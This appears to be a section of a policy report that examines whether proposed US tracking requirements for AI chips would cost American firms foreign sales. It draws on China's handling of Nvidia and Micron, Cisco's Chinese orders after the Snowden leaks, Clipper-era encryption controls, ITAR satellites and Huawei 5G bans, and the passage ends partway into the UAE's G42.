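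Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The risk of a backdoor evidently did not deter these buyers. Nvidia lost sales in China much more because of the two governments' restrictions than because of customers' distrust.

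### The Micron review

Beijing had used a security argument against an American chipmaker before, when it had no chip-tracking bill to cite. On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration opened a formal review of Micron. Seven weeks later it announced that Micron's products had failed the review and ordered critical infrastructure operators to stop buying them. The regulator alleged serious security problems but published no technical details.

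The ruling also affected companies it did not cover. Geopolitechs describes private firms becoming very cautious about Micron, and the company's revenue in China suffered. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to Chinese data centres because the business had never recovered. Not every accusation has had this effect. A Chinese cybersecurity association with official backing called for a review of Intel, but the government had taken no substantial action by the time of the Nvidia summons.

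Micron's case weakens the idea that China would not have acted against Nvidia without the tracking proposals. Chinese officials have been more careful with Nvidia than with Micron, probably because Nvidia is harder to replace. Buyers could get ordinary memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese suppliers, but AI chips were scarce. Because their guidance on Nvidia was informal, officials could discourage purchases in one month and approve some in another. A published finding that Nvidia's chips were unsafe would have made it awkward to allow H200 imports a year later, which may be why the H20 inquiry never produced one.

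### Was tracking a pretext?

On one reading, China's concern about tracking was a pretext. Beijing wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, Lutnick had offended its leaders, and the American tracking proposals gave officials a respectable reason for a decision they had largely made already. Officials also had other objections to the H20. In March 2025, before lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the Financial Times reported that China's planning agency was promoting energy-efficiency rules for data centres that the H20 did not meet. In August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, and also outdated and bad for the environment. If tracking was only a pretext, an actual mandate might change what officials say about Nvidia without changing what Chinese companies can buy.

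On the other reading, the bill gave officials who favoured domestic chips a winning argument. Chinese technology companies wanted the H20 because they needed computing power, and they could answer an appeal to buy domestic chips by saying those were slower and hard to get. A security warning is much harder to dismiss, especially one that cites American lawmakers. If so, the bill made the restrictions come sooner, or go further, than they otherwise would have.

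Nvidia supports the second view. In its August 2026 filing, it warns that even draft bills can hurt its business, and gives the H20 as an example, saying that the Chinese government's public questions about the chip discouraged customers from buying it. Nvidia opposes mandatory security features, so it has an interest in making the proposals look harmful. In the filing, it also blames US export controls and direct Chinese restrictions for its losses in China.

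Fear of a backdoor may also have played a part. The guidance was strongest for government and security work, where officials who believed in the risk would be most careful. But it is harder to explain why such officials would later let leading Chinese AI companies train models on H200s. The limits on those purchases match the abilities of domestic chips fairly closely, since Chinese chips were already adequate for running models but less suited to training them.

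If the tracking proposals were the main cause, Beijing should have been tougher on products with a tracking allegation than on those without one. Its record does not fit that pattern:

| Product | Public security allegation | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| Micron memory, 2023 | Serious problems, without technical details or any mention of tracking | Formal ban for critical infrastructure |
| H20, 2025 | Possible tracking and remote shutdown | Summons, and guidance against buying |
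| RTX Pro 6000D, 2025 | None | Order to stop testing and cancel purchases |
| H200, 2026 | General concerns about security and dependence | Small batches admitted, bulk imports refused |

Beijing treated the H20 more mildly than Micron's memory or the RTX Pro 6000D, though the H20 was also more useful to Chinese companies than the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing was evidently willing to restrict American chips without citing tracking concerns. This is the best evidence that those concerns were a pretext, but it cannot rule out that they had a smaller effect on the H20.

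Beijing's reaction to the bill's progress in 2026 supports the same conclusion. In July senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which made a tracking mandate much more likely than it had been a year earlier. The Chinese embassy objected, but the statement Chow quotes was about damage to supply chains and the politicising of trade, not backdoors. A month later Beijing allowed the first H200s into the mainland. Its companies' need for computing power may have outweighed its fear of tracking, but the decision is still hard to reconcile with the bill having a large effect.

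The order of events in July 2025 doesn't show whether the bill contributed to the campaign against H20 purchases. If regulators told companies to stop buying H20s before the summons, the summons did not start the campaign. But the bill had been public since May, so it could have influenced that earlier guidance too. To find out whether it did, outsiders would need to see the notices or learn how officials argued for them inside the government, and neither the notices nor those arguments are public.

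Beijing would probably have discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips even if nobody in Congress had proposed tracking them, but the proposals may have affected the timing and strength of the campaign against the H20. A law could have a larger effect than a proposal, because in 2025 Nvidia could truthfully say that no tracking requirement existed. Under a mandate, it would have to persuade customers that the required feature was harmless, and a regulator looking for a reason to refuse its chips could cite the law.

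## Foreign buyers and US networking equipment after the Snowden leaks

In 2025 Chinese officials accused Nvidia of hiding functions in its chips but published no proof. Foreign buyers of American networking equipment had published evidence from June 2013, when newspapers began to print classified files from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some of the files described how the agency got inside routers and servers made by American companies. Cisco, the leading American maker of networking equipment, then did poorly in China for two years. This is the closest past case of customers learning that US hardware might serve US surveillance. Cisco reported its orders by country, so we can compare China, which had its own suppliers, with countries that did not.

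### Implants and intercepted shipments

The first Snowden stories were mostly about phone records and data held by internet companies. Hardware came up in December 2013, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published an internal NSA catalogue of tools for getting lasting access to particular devices. The catalogue included implants for firewalls made by the American companies Cisco and Juniper and by China's Huawei, so switching to a Chinese supplier would not necessarily have kept the agency out.

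In May 2014 reporters described how some of the implants got into the equipment. The NSA intercepted routers and servers on their way to foreign customers, planted surveillance tools, repackaged the devices with a factory seal and sent them on, according to TahawulTech's *Cisco's Chambers requests Obama intervention*. Photographs showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box. In *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes a fuller version of the NSA document, which describes an implanted device that contacted the agency after several months and gave it a way to explore the customer's network.

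Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May 2014 to ask him to curb NSA surveillance. He argued that American companies benefited from confidence in an open, global internet, and that the allegations about the NSA were damaging that confidence (Scuiletti, 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). Chambers later called for "rules of the road among countries" against tampering with supply chains, according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes*.

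### Cisco's orders in five emerging markets

On each quarterly call with analysts, Chambers reported how product orders had changed from a year earlier. The table covers seven calls, starting with Cisco's *Q1 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013). That call covered the first full quarter after the leaks, which ended in October 2013 (the company's financial year starts in the summer). A dash means Chambers left the country out of the prepared summary.

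| Date of call | China | Brazil | Russia | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | −18% | −25% | −30% | −18% | −18% |
| February 2014 | −8% | – | – | – | – |
| May 2014 | −8% | −27% | −28% | −1% | −3% |
| August 2014 | −23% | −13% | −30% | +18% | – |
| November 2014 | −33% | – | – | +6% | – |
| February 2015 | −19% | −8% | −16% | +11% | +21% |
| May 2015 | −20% | −10% | −41% | +6% | +53% |

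The falls in orders from China compound, because each is measured against the same quarter a year earlier, which was often already bad. The worst fall, reported in Cisco's *Q1 2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), was 33 per cent, after one of 18 per cent the year before. That left orders 45 per cent below their level of two years earlier (0.82 × 0.67 = 0.55).

In November 2013, after Cisco announced a disappointing quarter, an analyst asked its managers whether the NSA stories were hurting American brands, noting that Russia was down even more than China. Chambers replied that the stories were having an impact in China but that the effect across emerging markets was "fairly nominal". Another executive, Rob Lloyd, added that the issue was making more customers pause. The managers could have used the NSA as an excuse for the poor results, which makes their answer somewhat more credible, although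 they also had reason not to alarm customers.

The figures support Chambers. In November 2013 orders in China fell by 5 percentage points less than the average for the other four countries, and in May 2014 by 7 points less. By February 2015 orders in China were doing 21 points worse than in the other four, and in May 2015 22 points worse. So the loss specific to China appeared about a year after the first leaks.

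This comparison can't establish the cause, partly because Russia was a poor match for China by 2015. A well-known statistical study of the leaks, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, has a better design but measures Google searches. It found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Buyers of network equipment may have reacted differently, because replacing a network takes money and months of work, while changing a search takes neither.

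### What else happened in 2013 and 2014

Cisco's orders from emerging markets swung from 13 per cent growth to a 12 per cent decline within two quarters in 2013. The leaks began in the middle of that period, but investors also pulled money out of emerging markets that summer, after the US Federal Reserve hinted that it would buy fewer bonds. Currencies fell sharply in Brazil and India. India and Mexico had been among Cisco's better markets the year before, according to Cisco's *2013 Annual Report* (2013), but orders from both fell abruptly, by 18 per cent.

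Cisco also had problems unrelated to the leaks. It was replacing its most expensive routers and switches, which made customers delay purchases, and it was giving up unprofitable sales of television set-top boxes. American telecoms and cable companies, which had no reason to avoid American suppliers, cut their orders by 10 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2013. Cisco's total revenue fell by 3.0 per cent, to $47.1 billion, in the year to July 2014 (Cisco 2014), and most of that fall probably had little to do with the NSA.

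The news about intercepted shipments could explain the steeper drop in China after May 2014, but other events that month could explain it equally well. On 19 May the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Three days later Beijing announced security vetting for important technology products, and within a week of that Bloomberg reported that officials were pressing Chinese banks to replace IBM servers. A bank that dropped an American supplier that summer might have been reacting to the NSA, to its own government or to both. Chambers had already blamed "economic and political dynamics" in China that February, according to Cisco's *Q2 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014).

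Some Chinese companies had started replacing American equipment before the Snowden leaks. Alibaba began phasing out IBM, Oracle and EMC products several years earlier, mainly to save money, and switched off its last large IBM machine in May 2013. In 2012 the state-owned carrier China Unicom removed Cisco routers from part of its backbone network.

Huawei was growing quickly too. Its annual reports show that revenue in the division that sells to businesses and governments rose by about 26 per cent in 2012, 32 per cent in 2013 and 27 per cent in 2014. These worldwide figures show no general surge after the leaks, though they don't rule out a jump in China. H3C, another of Cisco's main rivals in China, belonged to the American company Hewlett-Packard, which did not agree to sell a majority stake to a Chinese buyer until May 2015. Some customers who left Cisco for a Chinese brand were therefore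 still buying from an American-owned company.

### China's procurement list

China's central ministries buy much of their routine equipment from a list approved by the finance ministry. Cisco had 60 products on the list in 2012 and none by late 2014, according to a Reuters analysis published in Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015). Over the same two years the list grew by more than 2,000 products to just under 5,000, and Chinese makers accounted for almost all the increase. The number of foreign brands fell by a third, and more than half of those with security-related products disappeared from the list, which suggests that officials worried most about products where a backdoor would do the most harm.

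Losing a place on the list was much milder than a ban. The list covered smaller direct purchases, and ministries could still buy other goods by competitive tender, as Republikein's *China drops leading tech brands for certain state purchases* explains. It did not bind local governments, state-owned enterprises or the armed forces. Cisco insisted in International Business Times' *China Bans Apple, Cisco Systems From Government Use* that it could sell to all Chinese government and business customers. Some absences may not have been Beijing's decision, since Intel said its McAfee security business had not applied that year, according to Fortune's *Why China is making life miserable for big U.S. tech* (2015).

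The timing is also unclear because Reuters compared 2012 with late 2014, so China may have dropped some of Cisco's products before the leaks. People close to the market disagreed about the motive, much as they later did over the H20. Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Reuters that the Snowden affair had become a real concern for China's top leaders. An executive at a Western technology firm called the security concerns a pretext for building up Chinese industry and helping it expand abroad.

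### Countries without a supplier of their own

Germany is a good test of whether distrust alone drives customers away. In October 2013 the German press reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, and public anger was intense. Germany had no domestic equivalent of Huawei, although European firms such as Alcatel-Lucent made some competing equipment. Cisco's German orders still grew by 5 per cent in the quarter covered by its *Q3 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014), and by 16, 6 and 12 per cent in the next three quarters.

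In June 2014, the German government announced that it would end a network services contract with the American company Verizon and give the work to Deutsche Telekom. The government could act on its distrust fairly easily because a capable domestic company could take over the service. German businesses that wanted to stop using Cisco had no such easy alternative, and many may not have wanted to switch.

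In September 2013 Brazilian television reported that the NSA had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and Mexico's, Enrique Peña Nieto. Neither country had a large networking company of its own. By May 2014 Cisco's orders were down 27 per cent in Brazil but only 3 per cent in Mexico. A year later, Cisco's *Q3 2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015) reported orders down another 10 per cent in Brazil and up 53 per cent in Mexico. The difference probably reflects Brazil's economy, which was stagnating and then fell into recession. Surveillance doesn't explain it, because both presidents were reported targets.

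The same goes for much of Asia. In August 2014 Cisco reported that orders from the region's emerging countries other than China and India were down 34 per cent, a steeper fall than in China. Chambers blamed economic and geopolitical trouble in several countries, including Thailand, where the army had just seized power, according to Cisco's *Q4 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014). By February 2015 Cisco's emerging markets outside Mexico and the four largest (Brazil, Russia, India and China) were growing by 8 per cent, according to its *Q2 2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015).

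The decline in Russian orders is harder to interpret. Russia had no domestic equivalent of Cisco, yet orders kept falling. But it faced Western sanctions after it annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the oil price and the rouble collapsed later that year. Order figures don't show whether a Russian company switched to Huawei or bought nothing.

These countries show little sign that buyers without a domestic supplier left Cisco because of the leaks. China, which had strong domestic suppliers and a government that wanted to promote them, is the only large market with a lasting gap that the economy doesn't readily explain. This is only weak evidence that distrust reduces sales mainly where buyers have an alternative supplier, because China differed from the other countries in several ways.

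### The loss forecasts

The best-known predictions of commercial damage were about cloud computing. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, forecast that the leaks would cost American cloud companies $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. Its analyst Daniel Castro took projections of the foreign cloud market and assumed American firms would lose 10 per cent of it in the low case and 20 per cent in the high case. The 10 per cent came from an industry survey in which about one in ten of roughly 200 respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider.

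A few days later James Staten of the research firm Forrester argued that the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016, or about a quarter of the industry's revenue. Staten started with ITIF's high estimate and added the business that American customers would move abroad and lost sales of hosting and outsourcing. He also included losses among foreign providers whose own governments spied, so part of the $180 billion was not a loss to American companies.

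Neither forecast can be checked directly, because nobody knows what sales would have been without the leaks. Forrester's figure looks far too high. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, to about $12 billion, and by 2015 Forrester expected a much smaller loss. ITIF, by contrast, predicted in a 2015 report that the total would probably far exceed $35 billion because the damage had spread beyond cloud computing, but it supported this with examples of lost business and did not calculate a new figure.

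Both forecasts were weak because they treated survey answers as lost market share. A manager who cancels one project with an American provider may keep ten others, or give the cancelled one to a different American company. Forecasts that a chip security mandate will drive buyers away often also rely on what customers and officials say they will do.

### How long the loss lasted

On every quarterly earnings call from November 2013 to May 2015, Cisco reported that its orders in China had fallen from a year earlier. In February 2016 the new chief executive, Chuck Robbins, reported growth of more than 60 per cent in China, according to The Register (2016). If that figure refers to orders, as Cisco's country figures usually do, orders were about 19 per cent higher than three years earlier, despite declines of 8 and 19 per cent in the same quarter of the two previous years (0.92 × 0.81 × 1.60 =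 1.19). A few large deals can distort a single quarter, but Robbins said the growth was well balanced across products.

The slump in China therefore lasted roughly two years. By the end, Cisco was talking more about the economy than about trust. Vanian (2015) reported in *Cisco Feels the Pain of a Weakened China Economy* that the company's stated concern in China in November 2015 was weak growth. Cisco as a whole had recovered sooner, with record revenue for the year to July 2015 (Cisco, 2015).

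Cisco took several steps to win back trust. It shipped equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them, making it harder for the NSA to tell which boxes to intercept. It also let customers examine hardware and source code at a secure company site. Inspecting the source code might reveal a flaw built in at the factory, which the change of address did nothing to prevent, but it would miss a device added in transit.

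It is hard to tell whether either measure worked. German orders were growing well before the false addresses became public in March 2015, and Chinese orders were still falling two months later. By the time sales in China recovered, Cisco had promised to invest more than $10 billion there and agreed to a joint venture with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The Chinese government may have cared more about the investment and a local partner than about the false addresses.

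Cisco had regained Chinese customers after the surveillance scandal, but it could lose them again whenever relations between the two governments broke down. In August 2019, six years after the leaks, Robbins said that Chinese state-owned enterprises were no longer inviting the company to bid. The two countries were in a trade war, and the United States had just blacklisted Huawei.

### Why AI chips are different

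Chinese customers could replace Cisco's equipment much more easily than they can replace Nvidia's best chips. Huawei and H3C made routers and switches that were good enough for most uses and often cheaper. Networking equipment from different makers follows common standards, so a customer could swap one device at a time and keep the rest running. Nvidia's customers would have to convert software written for CUDA. Huawei could also make more routers when orders rose, because in 2014 it still had full access to foreign factories, whereas a shortage of memory limits its AI chip production. Nvidia should therefore lose fewer sales than Cisco did from the same amount of distrust, at least until Chinese supply catches up.

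Routers also carry their owners' communications, which is why the NSA wanted access to them. A location check exposes far less, so customers should find it easier to accept if they believe it does nothing else.

The effect of secrecy is less clear. The NSA hid its implants, and their discovery made buyers doubt every earlier assurance. Congress is debating chip tracking in public, and customers could study the law and the mechanism before buying, so a mandate could do less damage than the leaks did. But Cisco could present itself as a victim and complain to the president, while a chipmaker would be carrying out the tracking itself. The NSA also chose its targets, so most of Cisco's customers could assume their equipment was untouched. A mandate would apply to every covered chip sold abroad, so even buyers of no interest to American intelligence would have to decide whether to accept tracking.

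## Encryption, satellites and Huawei networks as precedents

Cisco's foreign customers learned about the NSA's implants only after buying the equipment. In three other disputes, buyers knew about an American condition, or had heard an American warning, before ordering. American encryption policy in the 1990s shows who gains when a government wants access to a product. Satellite export rules after 1999 show how many sales companies can lose over an openly declared condition when good substitutes exist. Washington's campaign against Huawei's telecom networks shows how customers respond when told that equipment they like is a spying risk.

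### How the Clipper chip gave the government access

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones that would encrypt calls strongly but let the government decode them. It relied on key escrow, which means that someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, describe the system, which worked roughly as follows:

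1. Two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the call with Skipjack, a secret algorithm from the NSA.
2. Each chip also sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field", which contained the temporary key, locked with the chip's own permanent key.
3. The government held a copy of every permanent key in two halves, one at its standards agency and one at the Treasury.
4. With legal authority, investigators could get both halves, unlock the field and decode the call.

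Nobody had to use Clipper, but the government planned to buy so many of the devices that the rest of the market would follow.

The standards agency asked for comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. Privacy groups didn't trust federal agencies with the keys, and cryptographers objected that a central store of keys was itself a weakness. Twenty-six large computer companies, including Apple and IBM, doubted that the plan made commercial sense. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the access field by brute force while keeping the strong encryption.

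The administration then tried to get similar access through software, using export rules as leverage. At the time, companies could generally export encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits. In October 1996 the administration offered to let them export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build products with recoverable keys. A 56-bit key takes up to 65,536 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one, because each of the 16 extra bits doubles the number of possible keys. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop key recovery, though it is unclear how many meant to sell it.

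Other governments mostly refused to take part. France supported the American plan, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it, and the European Commission rejected it in October 1997. The administration gave up on key escrow around then. In September 1999 it removed nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption.

### What foreign encryption suppliers gained

By 1999 foreign companies offered 805 encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, judged the foreign products about as good as American ones on average. An industry group that opposed the export limits paid for part of the survey. The product count does not measure sales, and the growth of the internet would have led to more foreign encryption products under any rules.

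The clearest winner was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided, and within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market. By then, encryption brought in 10 per cent or less of its revenue, so the restriction had cost American firms sales of other software too. But Brokat and Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, also sold products that added 128-bit encryption to a customer's existing American browser, so their customers got round the American limit and kept using American software.

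Foreign firms also advertised that governments had no access to their products. Estonia's Cybernetica promised "no backdoors", and Germany's Utimaco guaranteed that no national rule required it to deposit keys. Hoffman and colleagues quote a US advisory committee's complaint that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption products had a backdoor. Most had none, so the key escrow proposals had damaged trust even in products they did not affect.

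Estimates of the lost sales differ widely. One survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993, while a software industry group said $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its lower bound was a few hundred million dollars a year, which it considered significant but too small to settle the debate.

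The committee explained why lost sales are hard to count. A customer who expects trouble with export licences may never ask an American company for a bid, which leaves no record. A customer who asks but chooses a foreign rival may have cared more about price. If a company rejects an office software package because its encryption is weak, it is unclear whether the loss is the value of the whole package or only of the encryption.

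American companies still dominated world software sales in the mid-1990s, while the limits were in force, according to a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. The NSA tested 28 foreign encryption programs and found some weaker than advertised. Customers sometimes chose them because they could not measure encryption strength and had to rely on the label.

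The fear of lost sales probably did more to end key escrow than any proven loss. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute and concluded that industry's warnings about foreign markets were decisive. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when the administration launched Clipper, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at those warnings. Baker thought the government might have made the scheme acceptable by letting each country hold the keys for products sold there, but nobody wanted to try.

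### Where the Clipper comparison holds and where it breaks

Critics of chip security rules often cite the Clipper chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that Clipper hurt American companies' reputation and sales, while European and Asian rivals gained by selling privacy. The paper gives no figures. It predicts that the Chip Security Act would create similar openings for chipmakers in Europe and Israel. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also uses Clipper as a warning, but against features that let an outsider break into or disable a chip, and it does not discuss location checks.

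The comparison is strongest on trust. Clipper shows that a proposal can hurt companies that never adopt it, and that rivals will exaggerate what it does. Disclaimers may not help much. In response to Nvidia, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. But under the bill's disclaimer, they are only not required, and a foreign rival could easily point this out.

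The analogy between Clipper and a location check fails because the government would learn different things from each. Clipper gave access to the content of calls, which customers buy encryption to protect. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, which most data centre owners don't keep secret from their suppliers. A buyer can object to Clipper even if it works exactly as described, whereas the main objection to a location check is that it might do more than its designers admit.

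The evidence of lost sales also comes mostly from export limits on encryption rather than from the Clipper chip. Few foreign customers ever had the chance to buy or refuse a Clipper phone. Brokat won its bank customers because export limits had made American browsers weaker, much as later limits made Nvidia sell weaker chips in China. The encryption case is therefore better evidence about export controls than about mandated security features.

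Substitutes for American encryption were also far easier to make than substitutes for AI chips. Michael Froomkin, a law professor, argued in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that wiretap-ready American products would lose sales if comparable local products were available. Such products were available, because a small team could write good encryption software and copy it for almost nothing. No company in Europe or Israel makes AI chips on a scale close to Nvidia's, and China's output depends on scarce memory.

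### Satellites free of American parts

Satellites are a better test of conditions placed on hardware. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. A congressional committee later concluded that the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes had given China knowledge useful for missiles while helping investigate this and earlier failures. Congress moved commercial satellites back onto the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons, effective March 1999.

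Under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a single listed American component could make a European satellite subject to US licensing, and Washington would not approve launches from China. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, responded with satellites it advertised as "ITAR-free". Operators could launch them on Chinese rockets, which were cheaper than Western ones. About seven were launched this way between 2005 and 2012, for customers in China, Hong Kong, Indonesia and France.

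The label turned out to be wrong, because Thales had failed to remove every American part despite a strong commercial reason to do so. In 2013 the State Department found that Aeroflex, an American electronics company, had exported controlled components without the right licences, and some had ended up in Thales's satellites. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty, and Thales gave up the product line.

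The American share of the world satellite market fell sharply after 1999. US companies earned about 63 per cent of satellite manufacturing revenue in the late 1990s and about 42 per cent in the mid-2000s, according to the Satellite Industry Association. Ryan Zelnio, an engineer writing in The Space Review in 2006, found a fall from 83 per cent to 50 per cent for commercial communications satellites alone.

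Estimates of how much of this the controls caused are much further apart:

| Source | Period | Sales lost to export controls | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Industries Association, 2012 | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | $1.9 billion |
| US Air Force and Commerce Department survey, 2007 | 2003–2006 | $2.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Commerce Department survey, 2014 | 2009–2012 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $0.25 billion to $0.5 billion |

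Blaming the controls for the whole decline gives roughly the industry association's figure. World satellite manufacturing revenue was about $12 billion in 2006, so a loss of 21 percentage points was worth roughly $2.5 billion a year. The companies in the 2007 survey attributed about a quarter of that amount to export controls. They may not have counted customers who never asked for a bid, but they also had a reason to blame regulation for sales they would have lost anyway.

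Other causes could explain much of the rest. American manufacturers did unusually well in the late 1990s, when they were building dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar phone networks. Both networks later went bankrupt, and orders for large commercial satellites fell to a handful in 2002 after the telecom crash. Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, had trouble with the solar panels on its newest model. European manufacturers were merging into stronger companies, and governments paid for some of their development work.

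The weak euro may have helped European satellite companies win their first customers, but it can't explain why they kept them. The euro fell to about $0.83 in late 2000, which made European satellites cheaper for anyone paying in dollars. By the end of 2004 it was above $1.30, yet the American share had not recovered.

In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce Department's more flexible list, but kept the ban on sales to China. The market share figures don't show a clear effect. The American share of manufacturing revenue had already risen to roughly 70 per cent in 2013, and it fell to about 62 per cent in 2014. These figures include government satellites and depend heavily on which satellites are launched each year. Orders for large commercial satellites then collapsed again, and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for its own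 network.

Chinese operators had lost all access to American satellites. China developed its own large communications satellite and launched one for Nigeria in 2007 and another for Venezuela in 2008. European customers, who could still buy satellites with American parts subject to a condition, mostly kept doing so.

### Washington's warning about Huawei

The United States tried to drive buyers away from Huawei's telecom networks. From 2018, American officials told other governments that the Chinese government could use Huawei's equipment to spy on them or shut down their networks. They pointed to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist intelligence work, but published no proof of a deliberate backdoor.

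Several close allies excluded Huawei from their 5G networks, including Australia in August 2018, Sweden in 2020 and Canada in 2022. India left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, after a deadly border clash with China. Germany waited until 2024, when operators agreed to remove Huawei parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace Huawei's management software elsewhere in the networks by 2029.

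Fear of spying did not by itself lead Britain to ban Huawei's 5G equipment. British experts had inspected the company's equipment and code at a special centre since 2010. They found serious engineering defects, but did not think the Chinese state had put them there. In January 2020 the government let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British officials decided they could no longer vouch for its future products. In July the government banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. It expected the decision to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

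Many other countries kept buying Huawei equipment. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa and Thailand all have 5G networks that use it. Brazil kept Huawei out of a separate government network but let commercial operators choose it. In 2019 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, accepted that Huawei might be spying but asked what there was to spy on in his country.

Huawei's main attraction was usually its price. It often charged much less than Ericsson and Nokia for equipment that was as good or better, and Chinese state banks lent to its customers. The China Development Bank alone offered a credit line of $10 billion in 2004 and raised it to $30 billion in 2009. Operators that already used Huawei's 4G equipment could upgrade it cheaply, but if they switched suppliers they might have to replace much of it. In many African countries, Huawei had built most of the existing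 network.

Forecasts of what a ban on Chinese suppliers would cost depended on who made them. In 2019 the GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, estimated that a ban would add €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe. Strand Consult, a Danish firm critical of Huawei, put the cost of replacing Chinese equipment at only $3.5 billion, because operators would soon have to upgrade much of it anyway. The GSMA counted higher prices for new equipment, which Strand Consult largely left out.

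Huawei's overall sales held up surprisingly well. The research firm Dell'Oro put its share of the world telecom equipment market at about 28 per cent in 2019 and 31 per cent in 2024. Large orders within China account for much of this, so the figures don't show Huawei's losses in Europe. Even so, few operators dropped Huawei before their governments told them to.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Satellites after 1999 | Huawei networks |
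|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's loss from switching | Small for an added program, large for a whole software system | Small, because operators order each satellite separately | Large where Huawei equipment was already installed |
| Quality of substitutes | Comparable, and cheap to copy | Comparable European satellites | Comparable equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, usually at higher prices |
| Declared or hidden condition | Declared, though Clipper's algorithm was secret | Declared | Alleged hidden access, without public proof |
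| Did the buyer's government want a domestic industry? | Sometimes; India considered making its banks buy Indian security software | Yes, in Europe and China | Sometimes, as in India, but Australia had no large supplier to protect |

The first two rows explain most of what customers did without government intervention. Banks could add foreign encryption to an American browser at little cost, and satellite operators could order their next satellite from Europe, so American companies lost some sales in both markets. Leaving Huawei would have cost mobile operators much more, and most stayed until a government intervened.

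The satellite rules were public from the start, yet they still cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year by the companies' own estimates. The delay, the paperwork and the lost option of a cheap Chinese launch put customers off. A publicly disclosed location check that required a new licence every time a chip moved could do similar damage, even if nobody feared a backdoor.

Governments can override these commercial calculations to protect domestic industry or for other reasons, such as security. Australia had no large supplier of its own and banned Huawei mainly on security grounds. China is more likely than most countries to act against American chips because it is a rival of the United States and also has a domestic chip industry to build.

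The three cases suggest that a light location check would drive away few private buyers of AI chips while the alternatives remain slower and scarce. The risk of losing buyers would grow as Chinese chips improved, and it would be greatest where a government was already looking for a reason to exclude American suppliers. Three cases can't establish a general rule, though, especially when the estimates of lost sales are this poor.

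## How Gulf states and other third countries have responded to conditions on AI chips

Third countries, meaning chip buyers other than the United States and China, have mostly accepted American AI chips with conditions attached, even when the conditions were far more intrusive than a location check. China's government, by contrast, has turned away some American AI chips that Chinese companies wanted. Among third countries, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could bargain with money and energy, while Malaysia, Indonesia and the smaller European countries had less to offer.

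### What G42 gave up in 2024

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. It used a lot of Chinese equipment, and by 2023 American officials feared it would pass American technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its relationship with American partners, saying "We cannot work with both sides." By February 2024 G42's investment fund had also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

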